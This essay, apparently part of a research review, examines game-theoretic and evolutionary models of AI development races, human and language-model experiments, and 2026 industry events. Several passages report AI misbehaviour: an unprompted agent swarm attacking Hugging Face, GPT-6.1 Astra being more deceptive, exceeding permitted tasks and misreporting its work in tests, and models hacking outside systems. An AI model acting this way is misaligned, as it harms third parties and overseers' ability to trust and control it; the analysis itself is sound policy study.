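The 50% research share is less of a problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing power for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. That puts research at about 60%. One company's budget before takeoff is weak evidence about three companies during it, but the figure is at least close. The result also changes little if Gan assumes 25% instead of 50%. The contest removed first still accounts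 for 90% of the difference between racing and a common rule.

But even with a perfect record of research spending, we couldn't tell why the labs were going as fast as they were. Only the product of κ and π affects the hurdle, so a huge prize that depends little on arriving early could produce the same spending as a small one that depends on it a great deal. Fernández Domingos and Han remark that direct evidence on behaviour in AI races is limited in general.

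Gan's calculation shows that if takeoff is as dangerous and labs are as patient as the example assumes, ignoring the harm to other labs is not enough to explain why they would race at half of their capacity. Someone who rejects this conclusion has to dispute the danger, the patience or the speed, or name another motive.

To measure the contest's part, researchers would have to estimate κ without using the labs' research spending. They could check the model's predictions that a month's lead improves a lab's odds of commercial leadership over a rival by about 8%, and that a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other becomes the leader 55% of the time. Records of how many customers a lab gains by releasing first, and how many leave when a rival catches up, would help show whether leads are worth that much. If leads are worth far less, the labs' speed would need another explanation,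 such as impatience, a lower estimate of the danger or a mistaken belief about the value of being first.

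## What if labs imitate and react instead of calculating?

Gan, like most other modellers so far, assumes that labs weigh benefits against drawbacks and pick the best option. Managers may do something simpler, such as copying a competitor that seems to be doing well or responding to a rival's last move. An evolutionary game models the copying, so the mechanism is explicit even though no lab calculates an equilibrium.

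### A race among a hundred imitators

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, built an evolutionary model of an AI race that several later studies use. Teams compete in pairs to complete W rounds of development. In each round a team works safely, at speed 1 and at a cost c, or unsafely, at a higher speed s and at no cost. The two teams divide a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds, which gives these payoffs per round:

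| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Unsafe** | sb/(s + 1) | b/2 |

In Fernández Domingos and Han's experimental race, b is 4, c is 1 and s is 1.5. A safe team therefore earns 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe team earns 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one. The team that finishes first also wins a prize B, which the teams share if they tie. A team that always works unsafely has a probability p of a setback in which it loses all its earnings.

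Suppose the prize is 10,000 and the race takes 100 rounds at the safe speed. Han and colleagues measure success by the average payoff per round. Two safe teams each get half the prize, which is worth 50 a round, plus 1 from the market. An unsafe team finishes in about 67 rounds, so the whole prize is worth 150 a round to it and half the prize is worth 75. With p at 0.6, the averages are:

| | Against a safe team | Against an unsafe team |
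|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Always unsafe** | 61.0 | 30.8 |

The number of rounds can also be uncertain. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses a later version of the model in which the race continues after each round with probability ω. The race therefore lasts 1/(1 − ω) rounds on average, or 100 rounds when ω is 0.99.

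The population consists of 100 teams. Every so often, one team compares its average payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is how much more the other team earns and β is how strongly that difference affects copying. With β at 0.1, a team copies a rival that earns 10 more 73% of the time, and one that earns 10 less 27% of the time. Very rarely, a team tries a random strategy. No team needs to know the payoff table or predict what its rivals will do.

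If half the teams are safe, safe teams earn 25.8 on average and unsafe teams earn 45.9, so unsafe work spreads. Once every team is unsafe, each earns 30.8, although each would earn 51 if all were safe.

### When does unsafe work spread?

Two unsafe teams reach the prize s times as fast as two safe teams but keep it with probability 1 − p. If the prize is much larger than the income from individual rounds, both teams therefore do better by working safely when (1 − p)s is less than 1, that is, when p is above 1 − 1/s.

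The other threshold comes from a population split evenly between the two strategies. A safe team wins half the prize against safe rivals and nothing against unsafe ones. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against safe rivals and half against unsafe ones. It wins s times as fast as a safe team and keeps what it wins with probability 1 − p. If p is above 1 − 1/(3s), safe teams earn more and other teams copy them.

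When s is 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, unsafe work spreads and the teams earn more than if they were all safe. Between the thresholds, unsafe work still spreads, although the teams would all earn more if they were all safe. Above 0.78, safe work spreads.

Teams that calculate would behave differently in the part of this range where p is above about 0.67. There, the best reply to a safe rival is to work safely, so the game is a stag hunt and teams that trust each other can stay safe. Imitators can't rely on such trust, and with p at 0.7, safe work earns more than unsafe work only if at least 81% of the teams are already safe.

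Han and colleagues conclude that regulation would do harm below the lower threshold by slowing teams that gain from taking risks. This conclusion depends heavily on counting payoffs per round. Over a whole race, two safe teams earn 5,100 each and two unsafe teams earn 5,133 each before allowing for setbacks, so safety is better for both once the risk exceeds 1%. Counting per round makes sense if a team that finishes early can start another race for an equally large prize, which is hard to reconcile with a single race for AI supremacy. The calculation also leaves out harm to the public.

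Adding competitors widens the range in which unsafe work spreads against the teams' common interest. With five teams in each race, the upper threshold rises from 0.78 to 0.94 and the lower one stays the same, because one unsafe team can take the prize from all the safe ones.

A more cautious form of retaliation doesn't help. Han and colleagues included teams that play tit for tat, working safely in the first round and then copying their rival's previous action. This strategy often protects cooperation in repeated games because there is always more to gain from later rounds. Here, the tit-for-tat team falls half a step behind in the first round, never catches up and loses the prize.

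In their later study, safe teams can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down, but doing so slows the safe teams by the same amount. If the punishment is strong enough to halt an unsafe rival, safe work spreads whenever it is better for all the teams. Milder punishments can fail, and punishment can also hold back risky development that would have benefited the teams.

The results change when the prize is very distant. In a race of a million rounds, the prize adds almost nothing to each round's income. With the same b, c and s and no inspections, all the teams do better with unsafe work if p is below 0.5, but tit for tat can displace it once p is above 0.25. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in some long races. The gap between 0.25 and 0.5 arises because, in their equations, a tit-for-tat team suffers no setbacks even when it copies an unsafe rival for nearly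 the whole race, and the gap disappears if a disaster hits both teams.

### What if some firms have many more rivals?

In the basic model, every team competes with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the teams on networks, where each competes with its neighbours and copies only them. On a grid, where every team has four neighbours, the results hardly changed. On networks with a few highly connected hubs and many teams with few connections, unsafe work became much less common in short races.

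The payoffs above suggest why. Suppose a safe hub has 20 rivals, 19 of them safe and one unsafe, and p is 0.6. The hub earns 19 × 51 + 0.6, or about 970. The unsafe firm has only four rivals, all safe, and earns about 244. It earns more per race than the hub, but the hub's total is about four times as large, so the unsafe firm is likely to copy the hub.

This advantage comes from adding up the income from every race. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's income by its number of rivals, the results were again nearly the same as on a grid. In the example, the hub would average 48 and the unsafe firm 61, so the hub would tend to copy the unsafe firm. Which version is more realistic depends on what managers look at when they judge a competitor's success, and on how much it costs to compete in many markets at once.

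Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some firms permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, a small minority of such firms greatly reduced unsafe work among the rest. In very long races, making only the best-connected of 1,000 firms permanently safe was usually enough to make the whole population safe, even when firms would have earned more by taking risks. The finding probably applies better to the wider AI industry than to its leading labs, which nearly all compete directly with one another.

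### Can a handful of labs be a selecting population?

Elster objected that social scientists rarely show the feedback loop that a functional explanation needs. The economist Armen Alchian had proposed one for business in 1950. He argued that firms need not know how to maximise profits, because the market keeps the ones that happen to make money. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) quotes his central claim: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and profit to natural selection.

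According to the *Special Issue Introduction* to a journal issue on evolutionary theories of strategy, Alchian claimed only that the relatively better firms survive. Milton Friedman later went further and used selection to defend the assumption that firms maximise profit. In 1964, Sidney Winter asked when that would be true. He pointed out that firms can't pass on or copy a successful practice unless something preserves it and others can recognise it, and that selection is weak where competition is weak.

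Alchian's process works only if some firms fail. If careful labs regularly went bankrupt and reckless ones replaced them, recklessness would spread whatever anyone intended. But there are only a few leading AI labs, hardly any of them have gone out of business, and investors have kept several going through large losses. So bankruptcy is a poor explanation for why these labs cut safety.

In Han and colleagues' model, no team goes bankrupt, and selection happens only through copying. This can supply Elster's feedback loop, since unsafe work earns money, the earnings lead others to copy it, and the copying keeps it common. But a manager who shortens testing because a rival gained customers that way is acting on purpose, which Elster's conditions exclude.

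The number of labs also matters. Han (2023), in *Evolutionary game theory*, describes a simulated population of 100 development teams, such as companies or nations. Copying still works in a smaller group, but it becomes more dangerous. Suppose there are only two labs and p is 0.8. If both are safe, each earns 51. If one switches to unsafe work, it earns 30.5 and its rival earns 0.6. A calculating lab would not switch, because it would lose 20.5. But if a lab tries unsafe work by mistake, an imitating rival sees it earning far more and copies it, after which both earn 15.4.

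The mistake spreads because it hurts the rival more than the lab that makes it. In a population of 100, one unsafe team has little effect on the others' average payoff, so it gains much less relative to them. With 100 teams, safe work has the advantage once p is above 0.78. Applying the model's copying rule to smaller groups raises that threshold to 0.86 for four teams and to more than 0.99 for two.

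A harder problem is that the model's teams copy strategies based on the results of finished races. Nearly all the payoff in a short race comes from the final prize, but no lab has yet won the race to superintelligence, so labs can compare only what they have earned so far. Unsafe work always earns more per round in the payoff table, so labs that judged by income before any disaster would copy it however high the risk.

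The model is therefore better suited to product releases, where labs compete repeatedly and can see which products succeed. Even there, labs may learn slowly about rare accidents if there are only a few labs. If an unsafe release has a 10% chance of causing a serious accident, four labs that each make one such release have a 66% chance of seeing no accident.

### How do people behave in the race?

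Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online for their experimental race, and 340 finished it. Each played once, against one other person. After every round they saw both players' choices, earnings and progress. The prize was worth £2. The risk of a setback rose with a player's share of unsafe rounds, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected that people would work more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's choices in an earlier gambling task would predict their choices in the race. The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose unsafe work 56% of the time at both levels of risk, and the difference between the groups was only 0.03 standard deviations.

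They then added the 10% group, whose members chose unsafe work 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups. But the groups took part at different times, and 69% of the 10% group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age and sex, the effect of risk was not statistically significant.

These results fit poorly with the idea that players calculate. Among the simple strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han considered, the equilibrium is to work unsafely at 10% and 60%, and to start safely and copy the rival at 90%. If both players started safely and copied each other, neither would ever work unsafely, but real players chose unsafe work more than half the time.

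Imitation of successful competitors is not a good explanation either. The participants played only once and never saw how people in other races had done. Fernández Domingos and Han could match the overall rates with an evolutionary model, but only by making copying almost random. With their best-fitting value of β, a player has only a 62% chance of copying someone who earned 50 more.

Their further analysis suggested that players reacted to their rivals within each race. In one regression, the odds that a player worked unsafely were 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. This is the clearest pattern in the data, although part of it may come from differences between pairs. The regression they had planned in advance allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, a player who had just worked safely had only about a third higher odds of working unsafely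 after an unsafe move by the rival, and the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

Fernández Domingos and Han named their paper after another pattern, a link between falling behind and choosing unsafely. When both players had just worked safely, being one step further behind was associated with about 34% higher odds of an unsafe choice. This association was only just significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafely themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were ahead were more likely to do so again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that all these analyses were exploratory, chosen after their registered predictions had failed, and they warn against treating the associations as causes.

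Even if the effect of falling behind is real, it could come from calculation rather than fear. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, as the instructions stated. Someone who was sure to lose could therefore work unsafely at no risk and earn more in every round. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player who starts safely and then copies an always-unsafe rival finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6 on average. The rival wins the prize but keeps only 11.8 on average. Exposing losers to setbacks as well would help distinguish calculation from fear.

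The experiment also leaves open how much competition contributed to unsafe work. Every participant had a rival, and unsafe work always paid more in the current round. People might have taken many of the same risks alone, so measuring the effect of a rival would require a comparison group without rivals.

### What do language models do in the same race?

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Among people, it was 56%.

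The table compares some of the results at each maximum risk with two theoretical benchmarks. The evolutionary prediction assumes that players copy success closely. The best common policy earns the most if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evolutionary prediction** | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| **Best common policy** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
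| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **Claude Opus 5** | Nearly all | Almost none | Almost none |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 comes closest to calculating. Its choices match the policy that two cooperating players would pick if they worked out their joint earnings, but they also fit the much simpler rule of avoiding unsafe work when the stated risk is large. Changing the prize while keeping the risk the same could show which it follows. Both explanations differ from the selfish calculation in the equilibrium models, where players with these strategies would still work unsafely at a 60% risk.

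GPT-5-nano's choices barely changed with the risk, so they look more like a fixed habit. Claude Sonnet 5 behaved more like the human players in one respect. When Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move, the rival's previous move accounted for about half of the predictive weight for both people and Sonnet 5. But people were much harder to predict than Sonnet 5. Given one safe and one unsafe human choice, the statistical model correctly identified the unsafe one only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

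Pham and colleagues found more variety among people than within any one model. A program sorted similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because it used 340 people and only 60 records of play from each model. Repeated runs of one model are also more like repeated games by one person than games by different people. Still, if all the labs in an industry delegated decisions to the same model, they could behave much more uniformly than labs run by many different managers.

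A player's position in the race had no consistent effect on how often it chose unsafe work. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe work 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues suggest this happened because players who had already worked unsafely were more likely to be in the lead. The human results are also hard to interpret because a player's position depends on earlier choices.

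Changing the description of the executive's attitude to risk from the most cautious to the boldest raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, attitude to risk in the gambling task had almost no relation to how they played. The two measures differ because the gambling task records a person's earlier choice, while the description tells a model how to behave. If a lab used such a model to make development decisions, whoever wrote the model's instructions could affect those decisions more than the lab's position in the race.

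Pham and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and much smaller language model than most of those in the main comparison, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. A model with these weaknesses could still produce a plausible sequence of moves without calculating anything. The researchers did not run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, so the only evidence that Claude Opus 5 calculates is its choices.

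## How well do the models fit real labs?

Experiments in which volunteers race for £2 can show how people respond to a set of payoffs, but not which payoffs a company faces. Evidence for that has to come from what the labs have done. In 2025 and 2026 they wrote rules about their rivals, called for a slowdown, cancelled a release and signed an agreement at the White House. A model predicted such an event only if the model was published beforehand and ruled out other possible outcomes. It is much easier to explain an event afterwards, whether with a model or by appeal to competitive pressure.

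### A written best response

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which accompanied the 2025 revision, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's. The Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in 2026, when the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

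OpenAI's rule is close to a best response in the racing-to-the-precipice model. In the example where two teams took turns cutting their safety towards 0.5, the best reply to a rival whose safety s is below 0.5 is (1 + s)/3. A team facing a rival at 0.3 chooses 0.43, and a team facing a rival with no safety chooses 0.33. In both cases the team cuts its own safety but stays more careful than its rival, as OpenAI promises to do. Against a rival above 0.5, the best reply is to choose less safety than the rival, which OpenAI's rule does not allow.

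The condition about overall risk also corresponds to an assumption in the model. Abraham and colleagues assume that once one country accelerates, a second adds nothing to the danger. OpenAI requires its staff to check whether this is true. If two reckless labs were more dangerous than one, the rule would not permit the adjustment.

An older promise, in OpenAI's Charter, commits the company to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before OpenAI does (quoted in Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). In Armstrong and colleagues' model, OpenAI's enmity towards such a project would be zero. But the model gives each team a single level of enmity towards all its rivals, so it would need a small extension to represent both promises.

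Their 2013 model therefore predicted the direction of OpenAI's rule and part of its form. The simple prisoner's dilemma fits less well, because a lab that would cut its safeguards whatever its rival did doesn't need a rule that depends on the rival, though it might publish one as an excuse. An explanation based only on competitive pressure would have led someone to expect rivals to weaken safeguards, but not to expect a lower limit or a promise to help a careful competitor. These comparisons rely on what OpenAI has said it may do, and a better test is whether its safeguards change when a rival's do.

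### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

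Anthropic promised to take only one of the plan's three steps on its own, giving outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. Limits on the speed of progress would need an agreement among companies in democratic countries, and later among governments. In June, Amodei had already called for binding regulation modelled on the rules for aircraft.

Several competitors agreed within days. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access, and that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported a slower pace. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* reported that Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details remained to be settled. Musk's whole reply was "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier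 Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* judged that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the full plan.

Any model in which labs prefer a joint slowdown to a joint race, such as the prisoner's dilemma or the stag hunt, implies that they would welcome a joint slowdown. Askell and colleagues set out this reasoning in 2019. If the labs' leaders meant it when they said they would welcome one, the labs are not in a deadlock, in which they would be content to race.

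The steps Anthropic took alone are more informative than its requests to others. A lab loses ground if it slows down alone but loses little speed by admitting evaluators. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, faster detection of secret progress also makes a joint slowdown easier to sustain. That paper appeared twelve days after the essay and opens with it, so its model accommodates the call but did not predict it. And because admitting evaluators barely slows a lab, a lab in a prisoner's dilemma could do so and keep racing.

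In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it wanted to slow. The models partly support this objection, because a leader keeps its lead if everyone slows down equally. In the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, the leader wants to pause and the player behind wants to race. We would then expect OpenAI, which Karpf describes as losing to Anthropic, to refuse, but it agreed, at least in words.

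Anthropic was nevertheless preparing to sell shares to the public, and Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster. Labs that would accept a common rule but won't wait for one would behave this way, but so would labs that had no intention of slowing down. Explanations by competitive pressure also fit the call, because people who give them have always said that few want the race. But those explanations don't show why Anthropic would accept evaluators on its own and a speed limit only under an agreement.

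### Why did OpenAI hold back a model?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Anthropic launched a competing model, Sonnet 5.5, on the same day.

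Competitive pressure explains this event less well than any other that month, because a rival's launch should have made OpenAI hurry. Someone could defend the explanation by saying that other pressures were stronger, but they could have said the same whatever OpenAI did.

In the simple game between Lab A and Lab B, a lab tests in full if it expects the accidents caused by cutting its tests to cost it more than $30 million. OpenAI had reasons to expect large losses. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* mentions that Florida's attorney general had sued the company and asked a court to stop it deploying new models without outside safety checks. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents. A game that includes liability can therefore easily fit OpenAI's decision to shelve the model. None of the race models predicted that decision,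 although Askell and colleagues had named liability, regulation and customers as things that could make caution profitable.

A lab can also cancel a release without slowing the race. Most of the models concern how fast labs gain capability, and OpenAI planned to train the same base model further. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*. Postponing releases while development continues also gives rivals less warning of a lab's progress, so caution about a product could undermine restraint in the race.

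OpenAI also slowed its development. It had paused the training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. These pauses are better evidence of restraint than the cancelled release. A model in which labs always gain by racing can fit the pauses only if OpenAI had raised its estimate of the danger, which is plausible after the attack on Hugging Face.

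### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026 executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of control: each company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the results. The signatories will also meet regularly to develop standards. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that President Trump called it "morally binding" and Amodei called it "a start".

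In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan expects the labs to race as before because the accord sets no limit on speed. Turning the four layers into law would not change this. Audits could make safety research more productive, but the labs would use up part of the benefit. In Gan's main example, if productivity rose by a quarter and the labs kept their pace, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But racing labs would raise research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk would fall only to 66%.

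Gan published this in November, before anyone could know how the accord would turn out, so it is a real prediction, though an easy one to get right. The labs in Gan's model can't respond to each other, so an agreement that works by building trust could not slow them. Fudenberg and Koh let firms respond to each other, so if the danger is in the range where both racing and pacing are equilibria, regular meetings might lead firms to expect restraint from each other, and audits might help if rivals saw the results. The accord does not require companies to publish those results.

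A continuing race would fit Gan's model, an appeal to competitive pressure and ordinary cynicism equally well. Gan's claim about the offset is more distinctive. If audits push labs to devote more computing power to safety, the labs should also devote more to capability research, leaving less for customers. Figures on how labs divide their computing power could disprove this.

Antitrust law may help explain why the accord covers audits and leaves out speed. Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating on safety, and lists agreements to restrict output among the legal worries. Unlike an audit, a joint pause restricts output. Amodei thought some forms of coordination would need government support for this reason, while Altman replied that the companies could begin without an antitrust exemption. The equilibrium models leave out the legal risk of making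 an agreement, although Critch's story of the company boards includes it.

### What do the models leave out?

Game theorists usually treat a lab as one player with one set of aims. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leaders can approve or reject recommendations about safeguards, and a board committee oversees them. These people may disagree. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. At Anthropic, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 over concerns that AI firms were putting competition before safety.

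One reply, based on Satz and Ferejohn's argument, is that who wins a firm's internal disputes hardly matters when the market leaves the firm little choice. The Astra decision showed that the leading labs do have some choice. But the simplification of treating a lab as a single player still fits this case, because a single player would also ignore warnings at first and shelve a model later if its expected losses rose in between. The simplification would fail if the decision had depended on which executive was responsible.

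The players in most race models also know their payoffs, which stay the same throughout. Amodei's opinion of a pause, however, has changed. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the AI models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. Gan's model can represent this change. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong their exposure to dangerous systems, and labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common rule. As research becomes more productive, a month of delay becomes worthwhile.

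A modeller can therefore change one number and work out the consequences, but the model doesn't explain why the number changed. In 2026 it changed partly because of the race itself, since rivals learned about the danger from one lab's accident. Players can also alter their own payoffs. Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", presumably because impatient shareholders would penalise OpenAI for caution.

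The companies themselves disagree about whether safety and speed conflict. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said at the White House that trust and innovation do not conflict. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said of Astra that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that the model had become less likely to give up on hard tasks, but it overstepped its instructions. Persistence may well encourage both behaviors. But a model that misreports its own work is a worse product, and customers may avoid it.

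Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. The models can allow for this, since the tradeoff in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* can be set to zero. But if safer AI systems always sold better, labs would slow down for their own profit, and their leaders would have little reason to ask for a common limit.

Two-player models leave out most of the industry. Five developers of leading models signed the accord, so each has at least four rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a detection delay of 0.3, a firm needs to be 77% confident that its one rival will pace. If any one of four rivals could spoil the arrangement just as badly, and they decide independently, the firm would need to be about 94% confident in each of them. The models by Gan, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and by Han and colleagues allow for more players, but Gan's and Bueno de Mesquita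 and colleagues' models leave out the responses to rivals that make the two-firm model interesting.

Models of races between labs treat governments mainly as a source of rules, but labs influence those rules. In June 2026 a US order asked companies to submit new AI models for a voluntary government review. It allowed 30 days for the review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as a victory for the AI industry. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that in August the White House decided to show its framework for vetting AI models only to selected companies.

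Emery-Xu and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues also model states as players, and Fudenberg and Koh think their own results might apply to the United States and China. But a model in which states race while their companies lobby them would be a different game, with even more numbers to estimate. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers of a race between states: a rival may overtake, a war may start, and humanity may lose control of AI. Most race models omit the risk of war. Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American policy that assumes China is already racing could provoke it to start.

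Nobody has measured the danger either. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave competition between AI developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if practices did not change. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Their estimate equals a hazard of about 3.6% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. Gan's main example, a 75% risk in 18 months, implies an average hazard of about 92% a year, which is about 25 times as high.

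These figures don't contradict each other, because Gan's applies only to a takeoff and to a disaster that ruins every lab. But neither is a measurement, and the expert study describes its percentages as summaries of belief. The prize is no easier to estimate. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but that doesn't show how much of the value depends on arriving first.

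The best reply is that many of the results are thresholds. In the essay on superintelligence, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster reaches 10%. Someone who thinks the risk is between 15% and 75% can use this result without a more exact figure. A range of 5% to 15% includes the threshold, so someone with that estimate would need to narrow it to know which game applies.

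### Can free parameters explain everything?

A critic might answer that these replies make the models as hard to refute as the race stories. When a prediction fails, the modeller can add a player, change a payoff or raise the danger. If we apply the game between Lab A and Lab B to OpenAI, executives who dismissed warnings must have expected losses below $30 million, and executives who shelved Astra must have expected losses above that. Inferring the losses from the decisions would repeat the mistake of inferring pressure from its supposed effects, because no series of decisions could then count against the game.

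This criticism is fair to most explanations given after the event, including the liability explanation of the Astra decision. It is weaker when the numbers come from evidence other than the outcome. Insurance premiums, court settlements and OpenAI's own risk estimates could indicate how much the company expected an accident to cost. If those costs fell sharply while OpenAI's rivals and market stayed the same, and it became no more willing to release doubtful models, that would count against the liability explanation.

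A modeller also has to use the same payoffs to explain several events. If the labs' leaders meant what they said in September, the labs are not in a deadlock. If labs would race whenever they expected their rivals to, they are not in a harmony game either. Of the four games in the simple race, that leaves the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit outside evaluators, which could help show which game they are in, because reassurance about rivals can slow a lab in a stag hunt but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The result is harder to interpret if labs deal with each other repeatedly, because fear of retaliation can then slow them even when each would gain in the short run by racing.

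Some predictions hold whatever numbers are put into the model. In the two-lab game, for example, a law that makes accidents more expensive for both companies never gives either one a reason to cut its testing. But Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions about races, and both failed.

### Credible worlds and robust results

The economist Robert Sugden defended unrealistic models in his essay *Credible Worlds* (2000). One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of counters on a board and moved any counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The board soon divided into separate areas, even though the rule allowed counters to stay in mixed ones. No city works exactly like this, but Sugden thinks such a model describes an imaginary world that could be real, given what we know about people. If segregation arises there from mild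 preferences, it may have arisen in actual cities in a similar way.

Race models can show that some general assumptions about races are unsafe. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which every team dreads a disaster and still takes large risks, so we can't assume that sensible people would never do so. Fudenberg and Koh model one in which profit-seeking firms restrain each other without a regulator, so we can't assume that only force would slow a race. Both scenarios are credible, but they end in opposite ways. We need evidence about the real labs to find out which is closer to our situation.

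Another way to judge a model is to change its assumptions and see which results remain. A result that appears in many models is less likely to depend on a convenient detail in one of them. The table applies this test to common claims about AI races.

| Claim | Supported by | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| **The more a player gains by beating its rivals, the more it neglects safety** | Armstrong and colleagues, Emery-Xu and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, Gan | Few in the models, but *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a bigger prize also brings more danger |
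| **If the technology becomes safer, players take more risks with it** | *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Fudenberg and Koh, Gan | The total risk can rise in the first two, but falls in Gan's examples |
| **More competitors make a race more dangerous** | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, Han and colleagues, Gan | Armstrong and colleagues, in some races where teams know only their own capability |
| **Knowing more about rivals makes a race more dangerous** | Armstrong and colleagues, in most cases | Emery-Xu and colleagues, when luck matters enough; Fudenberg and Koh, when firms can respond |
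| **If one lab slows down, its rivals do too** | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Gan, when the prize is relatively small; Fudenberg and Koh, in the racing equilibrium |

The claim about the gain from beating rivals has the widest support, which is encouraging for proposals to share the prize. There is least support for the claims about information and about rivals slowing down when one lab does.

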